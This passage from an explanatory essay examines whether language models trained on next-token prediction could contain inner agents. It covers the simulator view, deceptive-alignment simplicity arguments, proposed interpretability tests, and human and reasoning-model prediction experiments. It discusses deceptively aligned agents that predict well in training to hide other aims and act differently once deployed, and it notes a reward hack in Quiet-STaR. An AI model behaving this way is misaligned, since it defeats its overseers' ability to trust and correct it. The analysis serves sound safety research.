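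Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A good predictor has to anticipate which mistakes a particular person will make. It also has to predict the results reported in scientific papers, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A writer may have spent an evening on a paragraph that the network has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token. Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs have a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they came to think as people do.

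Some readers objected that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title and last sentence make a claim about what the trained network is. Others objected to the comparison with being human, because being human is also an open-ended task that people never perform perfectly. Which task is harder depends on how well each must be performed. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was describing the direction of training, since log loss keeps rewarding improvement after a network passes human ability. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the argument in this narrower way to dispute the belief that a model can't become smarter than the smartest people who wrote its training text.

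The narrower claim is right, but it doesn't support inner agents specifically. Factoring takes a lot of arithmetic but doesn't require a goal. A lower loss may also be possible in principle without any design being able to achieve it. Nobody knows a way to factor large numbers within a forward pass, so an inner agent would incur the 110 nats of loss too.

### A general reasoner in a hard domain

Another argument is that a rule may fail on cases unlike those it came from, whereas a system that reasons about how to reach a goal can work out what to do in a new case. So if text is hard enough to predict, the best predictor will reason toward a goal. Defenders of this argument add that any good predictor has to decide what to think about, which takes a little planning. A weather model, for example, might simulate the clouds over one important region in detail and the rest roughly. The defenders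 concede that primitive planning may be enough for weather, but doubt that it would be enough to predict more than an hour of a scientist's original research.

However, allocating computation doesn't require an aim beyond the task. Attention layers in a transformer use learned formulas to set how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction. A network could learn to attend closely to the email about the photographs without reasoning that this will serve its goals.

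A more basic objection is that the argument starts from a finished agent. Even if a capable agent would predict well, gradient descent has to build it from parts, and a partly built agent may make predictions worse. Suppose it can't yet tell reliably whether it is in training. It will sometimes give a poor prediction to influence a reader who doesn't exist, and gradient descent will weaken the parameters responsible.

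Training pressure against such an agent may be slight. If it misjudges its situation on one token in a million and assigns the actual token a probability a thousand times too low, its average loss rises by 0.0000069 nats per token. By the Chinchilla estimate, adding about 17 million parameters to a network of 70 billion would reduce loss by the same amount. Judging when to deviate would also take up capacity, with no benefit during training.

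Defenders of the inner-agent hypothesis reply that an agent too weak to plan behaves like a harmless predictor, and that one able to plan can also hide, so the training loss would never differ from a harmless predictor's. But the same is true of a network that predicts correctly in training and prints error messages afterwards. Log loss rules out neither, so there must be some other reason to expect the agent, such as how compact it is or how easily gradient descent can reach it.

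Pre-training also gives an agent no practice at influencing the world. The training text stays the same whatever the network predicts, so the loss never rewards a prediction for its effects. The loss on later tokens can train computations at earlier tokens to help prepare later predictions, but it doesn't reward the network for steering the text.

### The simulator view

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed an alternative in the 2022 essay "Simulators". According to janus, training on prediction pushes a model toward the conditional distribution of its data, which gives the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Repeatedly sampling a token from this distribution and adding it to the text produces a continuation that the text's source might have written. In this view, the characters in the text may have goals, but the model that produces them is more like the laws of physics,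 which produce people's behavior without sharing their goals.

A model whose predictions favored one side of the dispute would have a higher log loss. Suppose landlords give in at this point in 5 percent of such disputes. A model that put the chance at 50 percent because it shared Ruth's aim would have an average loss of 0.69 nats, compared with 0.20 for one that put it at 5 percent. The same parameters also have to predict the landlord, who has the opposite aim and may write the next email. But log loss penalizes an aim only if it distorts the predictions. An agent that has a different aim, and predicts both people honestly for its own reasons, has no added loss on these emails except from the capacity it takes up.

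Critics compare the model to an actor who plays a chess champion and must use his own skill to come up with good moves. In the same way, any planning that goes into Ruth's emails happens inside the network. Critics think that a planner strong enough to be dangerous would have goals of its own. They doubt that each character's goal could simply be plugged into its machinery, and they expect its own goals to develop from whatever heuristics were useful in training. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, but people don't calculate how many descendants each action will bring them.

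Defenders of the simulator view agree that the planning happens in the network. They think that one planner can serve many characters by taking each character's goal as an input, and that a further goal behind these would add complexity without lowering the training loss. The example of Ruth and the landlord gives this reply some support, because predicting their alternating emails favors a planner whose goal can change from one email to the next. But the example doesn't show that a network has learned such a planner, or that a highly capable network would have no other goal.

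### From modeling an agent to being one

To model Ruth, a network needs to represent what she believes and wants, and to work out her next words from these. An inner agent needs an aim of its own, some knowledge of its situation, such as that it is a network whose outputs are predictions, and reasoning that leads from these to the conclusion that it should predict the text well. The model of Ruth and the inner agent could share a planning routine.

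Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect mesa-optimizers in systems that deal with people. People often optimize, so reasoning about them involves reasoning about optimization, and a system could use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. They suggested that predicting what someone will do might even require running something like that person's judgment, including motives for preferring one option to another.

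Base models produce text that seems to require modeling someone's motives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They say that completing this story requires modeling what both characters believe and want. That seems likely, but half-hearted references from jealous rivals are also common in fiction, so the network could produce the same continuation from a stock pattern. Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell whether it used such a pattern or modeled the characters.

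If the network has a general planning routine that takes a goal as input, adding another goal might take very few parameters. If it predicts Ruth with thousands of patterns about tenants, it has no such routine to reuse. Needing few parameters makes an agent with the new goal easier for gradient descent to reach, but log loss will favor that agent only if the new goal improves prediction.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, expect capable base models to have the machinery for long-term planning, because the models have to predict people, who plan for the long term. They think a model would by default use this machinery only for prediction, but that gradient descent might find it relatively easy to repurpose. They consider this especially likely when developers then train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results.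 Such training might start with a prediction of a very helpful person and strip away everything except that person's ability to pursue goals. The rest would no longer be useful, because the model has to predict everyone else's text in pre-training but not in reinforcement learning.

### How simple is the goal of prediction?

That essay is the fourth part of a longer work, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). That work opens by listing nine things a language model might be internally. It might be a loose collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens follow which, or a simulator with a set of people it can simulate. It might be an agent that aims at a proxy such as grammatical sentences, at low cross-entropy loss, at long-run accuracy, or at power in the world while predicting well to hide that aim. It might also be a general inductor, which considers every process that could have produced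 its data, or a predictive model of the world.

Hubinger and colleagues then ask which of these could reach human level on other cognitive tasks. They exclude the model of token transitions and the repertoire of people, because a good predictor needs to know about the world around a writer. Ruth's reply depends on what the landlord wrote, what photographs can prove and what a small claim costs. They exclude the agent with a proxy aim, because it should eventually predict worse than a model that tries to predict. They also exclude the collection of heuristics, arguing that predicting people should require some optimization. Here they assume much of what is in dispute. Even if they are right about models at human level, we can't infer from this what weaker ones contain.

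Among the remaining candidates, they compare direct predictors with deceptively aligned agents, which behave well in training only because this helps them reach a different goal later. The usual argument for expecting such agents is that the goal developers want is complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" takes a long description even for a system that understands the world, whereas a deceptive agent can have a very simple goal and work out during each run what its trainers want. Suppose, for illustration, that the simplest long-term goal takes 20 bits to specify and human preferences take 2,000. If a system's weight halves with every bit, as in Solomonoff induction, the deceptive agent starts with an advantage of 2^1,980 to 1.

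Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is different because nearly all of its difficulty lies in modeling the world, which both kinds of system have to do anyway. The remaining objective, "minimize cross-entropy loss", should be almost trivial to encode. If it took 25 bits in the same example, the deceptive agent's advantage would shrink to 32 to 1, which other differences between the two systems could easily outweigh.

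They see a difficulty in their own argument involving what they call the camera, which is whatever turns part of the world into data. For a language model, the camera includes both how events become text on the internet and how developers collect, filter and split up that text. A predictor has to allow for this whole process. If Ruth's emails reached the training data because she posted them on a tenants' forum, the landlord's next email will probably be less friendly than the average landlord's, since people are more likely to post disputes that went badly.

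The training data don't determine how the model should extend its idea of the camera to new cases, such as when there are several possible data sources or nobody is left to collect data. The simplest solution may be to consider every source anywhere in the world, which makes the model a general inductor. It might then treat its data as coming from a simulation, as in the universal-prior argument. Restricting the model to physical cameras avoids this but takes extra bits. A deceptive agent needs no built-in answer, because it can work out during the run which reading of the camera would give it the most power. But it needs a "camera" of its own to recognize how well its goal is being met in any state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues think the comparison depends on which camera has the shorter description, and suggest collecting data as simply as possible.

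Critics reply that if this argument were sound, training on every page that Reddit users had linked to with more than three upvotes would make deception much less likely than training on the messy mixtures that AI companies actually use, which they find very implausible. They expect the effects of data collection to be spread over a huge number of learned details, such as a slightly higher probability that landlords are rude if their emails appear on forums, rather than represented as one explicit fact that the network reasons from. They also say that a goal's simplicity depends on the network's own concepts, which training shapes. Something close to the reward might therefore be just as simple in a network trained by reinforcement learning as prediction is in a base model.

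This objection weakens the bit-counting argument more than its conclusion. A direct heuristic predictor has no separately stated goal whose length could be measured, so it may not belong in the comparison. But the critics have given no reason for log loss to favor a deceptive agent, and Hubinger and colleagues have two other arguments against expecting one that don't depend on counting bits.

Such an agent has to care about the future, because otherwise it gains nothing by behaving well now. Pre-training doesn't directly reward caring about anything beyond the current text, so this would be an additional step. The agent also has to know it is a model in training, and this knowledge helps only a little in predicting most text. A model that understands how developers select data can predict that selection better, and one that understands its own structure may be better at predicting papers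 about language models or text written by other AI systems. One reader argued that the benefit grows as developers clean their data more strictly. Hubinger and colleagues agree that models will acquire this knowledge eventually, but expect it to come later in pre-training than in most other kinds of training.

One proponent of the simplicity argument informally guessed that a purely pre-trained model has about a 5 percent chance of being deceptively aligned. A critic of the argument made roughly the same informal guess, assuming that pre-training alone had produced systems able to replace all human experts.

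### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More recent writers mostly take the simulator view of base models for granted and ask what happens when developers turn these models into assistants. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the assistant began as a badly underspecified character, which models then filled in partly from what people write about language models. Evan Hubinger commented that he basically agreed with everything in the essay except its claim about the effect of publicly discussing future alignment problems.

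Marks and colleagues hold that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They describe a range of views about where any goals in the finished system reside. The "shoggoth" view, at one end, is that the network itself has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. The "operating system" view, at the other end, is that the network only runs the characters and all goals belong to them. In the "router" view, which falls between these, a simple mechanism chooses among characters in a way that serves some goal, even though no character has that goal.

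They say people typically see base models as operating systems, and they set aside the more extreme view that a base model is already an agent that uses its predictions for its own ends. They are unsure which view is right for the trained assistant. They expect goals to stay with the characters because training tends to reuse existing machinery, much as evolution made wings and flippers from the same forelimb bones. Training can draw on the goal-directed behavior of a network that can already simulate people with many different goals, so there is less need to build an agent from scratch.

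Marks and colleagues start from a premise similar to the 2019 paper's, that machinery for modeling agents is reusable. But they expect this machinery to produce a better simulation of one character, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worried that the network would use it for itself. Which happens probably depends on the further training.

One of their experiments compares an assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its base model. The researchers wrote a user message that offered the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and ended the text just before the result. Claude prefers one of the tasks, such as calculating the odds of a dice roll, and strongly dislikes the other, such as planning to poison a city's water. In one example, Claude gave a probability of 88 percent to the side of the coin that led to the preferred task and 1 percent to the other side. Across 50 versions, half of which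 swapped heads and tails, it clearly favored the side that led to the preferred task. The base model usually gave each side about 50 percent.

A simulator should give 50 percent, since writers who mention a coin flip don't favor either outcome based on what Claude would prefer. But an inner agent that predicted well for its own reasons would do the same. The experiment also tested the assistant's preferences, which a base model with some unrelated aim would have no reason to share. The result counts against a base model whose preferences about these tasks distort its predictions, but it doesn't rule out an inner agent that predicts well for its own reasons. Marks and colleagues say that their observations give little evidence either way about where the goals reside.

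The opposing side fairly objects that calling a system a next-token predictor confuses what training optimized with what goes on inside the system, as *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues. People who infer from the training task that a model can't have aims make the same mistake. The claim that a base model is a simulator is about its internal computation, so it needs evidence about that computation.

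### What an experiment could check

Suppose a researcher keeps the emails the same up to the landlord's list, except that Ruth has told her sister she wants the landlord to keep the money so that she can report him to the housing inspector. Few tenants in the training data want this. If the model relies on direct rules about tenants, it should still expect Ruth to send the photographs, or change its predictions inconsistently. If it has a general planning routine, it should expect her to hold the photographs back. This test distinguishes stored patterns from a general planning routine, but doesn't show whether the model has an aim of its own.

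Researchers could use a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal values, to look for Ruth's aim inside the model. They could then test whether the model uses this information through activation patching, which replaces some of these values with values from another input. If the simulator view is right, swapping in the values for the unusual aim should change the predictions for Ruth's emails, and should change those for the landlord's emails only to the extent that he would respond differently to hers. The model should represent a different aim when the landlord writes, and none of these aims should persist when the next text is a recipe.

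If the model contains an inner agent, the same aim should be represented and active when it predicts Ruth's emails, the recipe and a page of computer code, and its predictions in all three should depend on reasoning about that aim. If researchers disabled the aim and the loss rose across many kinds of text, this would support the claim that the aim improves prediction, provided they had not also damaged machinery the model uses for other things. If the loss stayed the same, the aim might still exist, but log loss would not explain why.

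The two views also differ on how a model should respond to evidence that training is over and that a wrong prediction would have useful consequences. A simulator should change its predictions only as far as the evidence changes what a writer would say next. An inner agent that believes the evidence should predict less accurately, in whatever way serves its aim. But an inner agent might distrust the evidence and keep predicting as a simulator would, so a model that shows no such drop in accuracy could still contain an inner agent.

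Finally, researchers could test the toy model of 2019 by training networks of the same size on equal amounts of text about people with plans, while varying how many kinds of situation the text covers and how much those situations have in common. If variety favors search, networks trained on many unrelated situations should be more likely to compare possible actions internally, and should do better on new situations than networks that rely on stored rules. If training favors direct rules at that size, more variety should produce more partial rules and a higher loss wherever none of them applies.

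## People and reasoning models that deliberately predict the next token

An inner agent would predict deliberately, by reasoning about the target and how to predict it. Nobody has isolated such an agent in a base model, but people playing a guessing game predict this way, as do language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers have compared both with networks that predict in a single forward pass.

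### People against small networks

For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built a website where players worked through random passages of web text one token at a time. Players typed the token that seemed most likely to come next, then saw the right answer. Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses. Some were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory, and others came from a Facebook group.

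On average, the players were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, was right 56 percent of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, did better than every player. An earlier forum post by the same researchers, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, had given 49 percent for GPT-3. In that post, one player, who had guessed only 70 tokens, did better than a different model from GPT-Neo-125M, also with 125 million parameters.

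Practice made little difference, though no one practiced for more than a few hours. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy ranged from 26 to 32 percent.

The players also had to think in tokens, which often aren't words. In an example from a second game on the same website, an article about Maggie Valley in North Carolina breaks off after "The marketing director for the", and the player has to choose between "Prairie" and "Hay". "Hay" may be the first token of "Haywood", the county Maggie Valley is in, but it looks wrong as a whole word. The website for the first game helped players by accepting only valid tokens, and the researchers left out the 6.3 percent of positions where the answer was a line break or something else that players couldn't type.

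To see how much tokenization mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues recalculated the scores using only tokens that were whole words, about 62 percent of the total. The gap between people and networks shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the reduction was due to tokenization, because the filter also removes many rare names, and networks are much better than people at estimating how often such names occur.

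The networks might have had an unfair advantage if they had seen the test passages in training. The researchers checked this on another text collection, where GPT-Neo-125M was right 48.1 percent of the time on passages from its training data and 48.3 percent on held-out passages, so memorization probably doesn't explain the result. An earlier experiment by neuroscientists found a smaller gap between people and networks on a podcast transcript, where the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28 percent of the time and GPT-2 was right 36 percent.

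### Estimating a person's log loss

The guessing game measures accuracy, which depends only on the token the guesser thinks most likely. A network's log loss is easy to calculate because the network gives a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. No person can do that, but people can say which of two tokens is more likely, and by how much.

Let h(x) be the probability that a person would give to token x in some context, and let y be the token that actually came next. Since the probabilities add up to one,

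h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)], summed over all tokens x.

Suppose there were only three tokens, and a player thought one wrong token was twice as likely as the right one and the other wrong token was half as likely. The player doesn't have to state a probability for the right token, because it can be calculated from these ratios. They add up to 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the probability is 1/3.5, or 29 percent, and the loss is 1.25 nats.

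With 50,000 tokens this would take 50,000 questions, so the researchers used a sample of alternative tokens proposed by GPT-2 small, a network with 117 million parameters. They divided each ratio by the probability GPT-2 gave the proposed token, then averaged the results to estimate the whole sum. Most of the sum comes from likely tokens, which GPT-2 proposes often, so a small sample can be enough.

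This lets a clever player look for the token that seems machine-made instead of judging which is more likely. A player who thought GPT-2's proposals indistinguishable from real text would answer 50 percent every time. To prevent this, the researchers weighted the score. If the player's probabilities are h and GPT-2's are g, the chance that x is the real token and y the proposed one is proportional to h(x)g(y), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(y)g(x). The score multiplies the log of the player's answer by g(x) when x is real and by g(y) when y is real. Both cases then contain the product g(x)g(y), which cancels, so the best answer depends only on h(x) and h(y).

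Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages. The researchers report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the log loss. A perplexity of 20 means as much uncertainty as a uniform choice among 20 tokens, or a loss of 3.0 nats. The estimated human perplexity was higher than that of every network they tested, including a two-layer toy network with 14 million parameters.

This estimate is rough. With so few samples per passage, the method tends to underestimate the loss, by as much as 0.5 bits (0.35 nats) in a test on networks whose true loss was known. But players could choose only among eleven probabilities between 1 and 99 percent, and some found the scoring hard to understand. People who are bad at stating probabilities also get a worse log loss, even if their sense of the text is good. Shlegeris and colleagues think this explains part of the high perplexity, but they still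 consider the result reasonable evidence that people do badly on this measure.

Other estimates vary widely. Claude Shannon's experiment with two people put the uncertainty of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token. An often-repeated human perplexity of 12 comes from a study in which people rated how human sentences sounded. The study fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models and extrapolated far beyond them, so the figure is little evidence of how well people predict.

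### How far people resemble an inner agent

In the comments on the forum post, several readers objected that the players had hardly trained. The best human Go players, whom Go programs beat, have studied the game for years, but nobody has spent years guessing tokens. One reader argued that the brain predicts language all the time without our noticing, and that typing guesses into a website doesn't draw on this ability. He compared the test to attaching GPT-3 to a robot body, having it play the game through a camera without practice, and concluding from its score that it predicts text badly.

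Another reader suggested that the brain may be good at predicting what matters to us, such as what a speaker means or what mood they are in, and bad at predicting which of several equivalent wordings they will choose. Log loss penalizes errors in both. This fits the researchers' explanation of why people write better than GPT-2 but predict worse. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probabilities over all the likely ones, including those that differ only in wording no reader would notice.

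The players' results show that reasoning and effort don't make up for missing knowledge about style, punctuation and names. But gradient descent would train an inner agent on this task over trillions of tokens, whereas the most dedicated players had about five hours. The experiment is evidence that general intelligence and the right aim aren't enough for good prediction, but it didn't test which design would predict better with equal capacity and training.

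More recent research on reading suggests that the networks' advantage comes from predicting words that people don't expect. People take longer to read unexpected words, so psychologists use language models to predict reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. In studies since about 2022, which used larger models and more training data, the relationship has reversed, because the models predict words that readers don't.

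Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. A model will probably complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", but many readers never learned this or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Models also have nearly perfect access to earlier parts of the text. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to one, while people predict them much less accurately.

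The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, as Oh and Linzen acknowledge. If they are right, people predict worse than language models because they have memorized less, and reasoning harder about the next word would not help them much. For example, a reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born can work out only that the next word names a city.

### Reasoning before each guess

A fairer test of deliberation would give the deliberate predictor the same stored knowledge as the predictor it is compared with. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) came close with a method called Reinforcement Pre-Training. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model that could already write long chains of reasoning. They gave it an unfinished text and told it to reason step by step about the most probable next token.

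For each text, the model writes eight attempts, each with a chain of reasoning and a final guess. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its guess matches the real continuation and 0 otherwise. A guess may cover more than one token if it matches exactly and ends where a token ends. Reinforcement learning then changes the parameters to make reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely.

The researchers trained the model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Many tokens are easy to predict without thought, so they used a smaller model to find positions where the next token was uncertain and trained only on those. They then tested the model on 200 further samples, grouped by how uncertain the original 14-billion-parameter model was about the next token. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

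| Predictor | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ordinary prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reasoning without the new training | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| The same model after Reinforcement Pre-Training, reasoning | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Without the new training, the model was much less accurate when it reasoned before predicting. It guessed the next token correctly 41.60 percent of the time in one forward pass, but only 3.31 percent of the time when it reasoned first. Seven versions of the instructions, tested separately, gave accuracies between 3.0 and 6.0 percent. Formatting may explain part of the drop, since a guess that omits the space at the start of a token counts as wrong. But the result shows that a model can have good predictive machinery and a general ability to reason without being able to combine them.

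After training, reasoning beat ordinary prediction by 3.5 points on the easy split, 4.1 on the medium and 3.3 on the hard. On average, the trained model's predictions were about as good as the ordinary predictions of a related model with 32 billion parameters.

In one example, a lesson about vectors breaks off after the words "we can go over some". The model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible continuations and considers what usually follows a formula in textbooks. It is a deliberate predictor in a fairly literal sense, because it weighs candidates by how likely they are to come next. But it weighs them in written text, not inside a forward pass, and it predicts the next token because it was instructed to. The researchers also counted words such as "probably", which were much more common than when the original model solved mathematics problems. These counts can't show how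 much the model's guess depends on what it writes.

The results cover only mathematical text, and only positions where the next token was hard to predict. Even the easy split leaves out the tokens that were easiest for the original model to predict. The comparison also doesn't include a version of the same model trained on these problems by ordinary prediction, so some of the gain of three or four points may come from familiarity with this kind of text.

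More importantly for the question about log loss, the reward counts only correct guesses. Consider again the chess position from the beginning, where players choose among three moves 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time. A model that always names the most common move earns an average reward of 0.7. A model that names each move as often as players choose it earns only

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

The reward therefore favors naming the most common move every time, which is the opposite of what log loss requires. If we treated the frequencies of the model's guesses as its probabilities, a model that never named the other moves would have infinite loss whenever a player chose one. A model trained this way could still have useful probabilities for the next token, but we can't infer them from its accuracy.

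### Rewarding thoughts by their effect on log loss

Quiet-STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of Reinforcement Pre-Training, trained language models to write short rationales that help them predict the text that follows. According to Dong and colleagues, models could exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by repeating the target token in the rationale. Partly to avoid this, Dong and colleagues based the reward in Reinforcement Pre-Training on correct guesses.

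Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, returned to a reward based on probabilities. The model reads a text up to some point and writes a thought, c. It then gives a probability to the token x that actually comes next. A second copy of the model gives a probability to the same token without seeing a thought. The reward is the difference between the logarithms:

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p₀(x | context).

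Here p₀ comes from the copy, whose parameters are a slowly updated average of the model's own. A thought that raises the probability of the right token from 20 to 40 percent gets a reward of 0.69, and one that lowers it from 20 to 10 percent gets −0.69. Training makes thoughts with higher rewards more likely.

Averaged over the tokens that might come next, each logarithm becomes a log loss with its sign reversed. The expected reward is therefore

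(log loss without the thought) − (log loss with the thought).

Unlike a reward for correct guesses, this reward is based on log-loss, as ordinary pre-training is. It also discourages thoughts that merely commit to a guess. Suppose two tokens are equally likely. Without a thought, the loss is 0.69 nats. If the thought names one of them at random and the model then gives that token 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the loss is 0.11 nats half the time and 2.30 nats the other half. The average loss is 1.20 nats, so the expected reward is −0.51.

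The model could also write many thoughts and average the resulting probabilities. If two thoughts are equally common and give the right token probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, their average loss is 0.92 nats, but the averaged prediction of 50 percent has a loss of only 0.69. The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss, so the reward underestimates what a predictor with time for many thoughts could gain.

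Hatamizadeh and colleagues used RLP to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 170 million tokens of text. They scored only one randomly chosen token in each document. In their standard setup, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each for every scored token, or up to 32,768 tokens in total. For comparison, they continued the original model's ordinary training, once on the same 170 million tokens and once on 6 billion tokens. The 6-billion-token run took as much computation as RLP. The table shows the average scores on mathematics and science tests.

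| Training | Text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | – | 34.19 |
| Ordinary prediction | 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
| Ordinary prediction, same computation as RLP | 6 billion tokens | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

RLP beat ordinary training by 5.3 points with equal computation, even though ordinary training used 35 times as much text. It also beat Reinforcement Pre-Training, averaging 43.35 to 41.69 with the same amount of text and 42.86 to 35.68 with equal computation.

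The length of the thoughts mattered a great deal, apparently because the model needs room to work things out. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited the thoughts to 64 tokens, the average score after training was 11.50, far below the original model's. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it was 42.17, and doubling that limit added almost nothing.

All of these scores come from problem-solving tests, so they don't measure how well the models predict ordinary text, which is what the reward is based on. Writing out useful reasoning helps on mathematics and science questions, so training a model to do this could raise its scores even if its thoughts hardly improved its predictions of web pages. To learn whether deliberation gives lower log loss for the same computation, one would have to compare the model's loss after thinking with the loss of the model trained on 6 billion tokens, using text that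 neither had seen. The reward doesn't provide this comparison, because it compares the model with its own copy.

### When written steps help

Parity is a simple task in which writing out steps makes a large difference. An example is multiplying together 50 numbers, each 1 or −1. Changing any one number changes the sign of the product, so a rule that looks at only 49 of them does no better than chance. Learning part of the task therefore doesn't improve a network's predictions.

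In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to multiply a list of numbers. Short examples gave only the list and its product, while long examples also included the running product after each number, so that each step required only one multiplication. When long examples made up a quarter of the data, the networks still did no better than chance after more than ten million examples if they always output the most likely next token.

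The networks had in fact learned the long method. When the researchers sampled from the networks' probabilities instead, the networks wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and got the right answer whenever they did. They guessed the rest of the time and were right half the time, so their overall accuracy was 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 50 = 62.5 percent.

A short calculation explains why the most likely output was a guess. Let p be the share of long examples. Every long example begins its answer with the first number in the list, and so does half of the short ones, by chance. This makes the first number the most likely start. Given that start, the probability that the example is a long one is

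p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p/(1 + p),

which is more than one half only if p is more than 1/3. Below that share, the most likely next step is to stop, and the answer is then just the first number in the list. The networks showed the same threshold in the experiments.

Reinforcement learning solved the problem almost at once. In the simplest version, the network trains on those of its own outputs that are correct. Long outputs are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so the odds of a long output double in each round. If 25 percent of outputs are long, one round raises the share to 40 percent, which is past the threshold. Starting from 1 percent, passing the threshold would take six rounds.

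Tsilivis and colleagues point out that even a shallow transformer can also compute parity directly, by averaging the numbers with attention and then working out the sign from the average. Networks eventually learned to do this for lists of 11 or 12 numbers, but for 50 they would need an unreasonable amount of training, because no partial version of the rule improves their predictions. The same obstacle makes it hard for gradient descent to build a search from parts. Here it keeps training from finding the direct rule, though training can still find the step-by-step method.

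Written steps can also make up for a lack of layers on tasks that need many steps in sequence. The researchers found a similar pattern when networks multiplied five-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 percent after reinforcement learning. But when only a tenth of the seven-digit examples included written steps, none of three networks learned the long method in pre-training, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen it.

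### Parameters, computation and the training signal

Written reasoning uses the same parameters again for every token, so it can improve predictions without making the network larger. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, it gave a 14-billion-parameter model about the accuracy of one with 32 billion. Measured by parameters, this is a large gain. Measured by computation, it is very expensive. Suppose the model writes 1,000 tokens before each guess, well below the limit of about 8,000. Since the computation for each token is proportional to the number of parameters, one guess costs about

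(1,000 × 14 billion) / 32 billion ≈ 440

times as much as an ordinary prediction by the larger model. Anyone who can store 32 billion parameters would do better to use the larger model, at least on this measure. The comparison would come out differently for tasks where a larger network doesn't help, such as those that need more steps in sequence than its layers can provide.

The RLP results look more favorable because Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared models trained with the same amount of computation. A developer does that training once and benefits whenever the model solves a problem. But the model still has to generate thoughts each time it uses them to improve a prediction.

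In ordinary pre-training, a network can't write a thousand tokens of reasoning before predicting each word. In a 50-layer network, that reasoning would pass through up to 50,000 layers in sequence, while an inner agent would have only the 50 layers of a single forward pass. These experiments therefore can't show that an agent would have enough computation to reason within a forward pass, even where written reasoning clearly helps.

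Log-loss training does teach a network to write out its reasoning, but only as often as the people who wrote the training text wrote out theirs. In the parity experiment, a network that gives the long format its true share of 25 percent has a loss of 0.56 nats on the choice of format. A network that has learned from rewards to use the long format 99 percent of the time would have a loss of about 3.5 nats on the same data, since three quarters of the examples are short. This second network answers correctly far more often but predicts the training text much worse, so ordinary log-loss training would undo the change.

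The reasoning models also started with much of what an inner agent would have to develop during training. Dong and colleagues used a model that had already learned to reason, and they gave it its goal in the instructions. They then rewarded whole chains of reasoning, which the model could vary from one attempt to the next. In pre-training, internal reasoning would have to develop through small improvements to the predictions, and a reasoner that started at 3 percent accuracy, alongside a direct predictor at 42 percent, would at first make the predictions worse. It could gain influence gradually if the network used its output only where it helped, such as on a few hard tokens, but neither experiment tested whether training on log loss would make this happen.

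## Arithmetic and Othello: one general algorithm or many partial rules

The claim that training favors general reasoners because they need less capacity assumes that training replaces many rules with one compact procedure wherever such a procedure exists. Arithmetic and board games are good tests of this assumption because we know the compact procedure and can look for it inside a network. Researchers have found such a procedure in small networks trained on a single arithmetic task. They have instead found many partial rules in language models that do arithmetic and in a network trained on Othello, though they disagree about how to describe some of these rules.

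### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 plus 50 is 37. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign and gives a probability to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

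The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By studying the finished network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It places each number a at an angle w·a on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. The middle of the network then combines the two numbers by the identity

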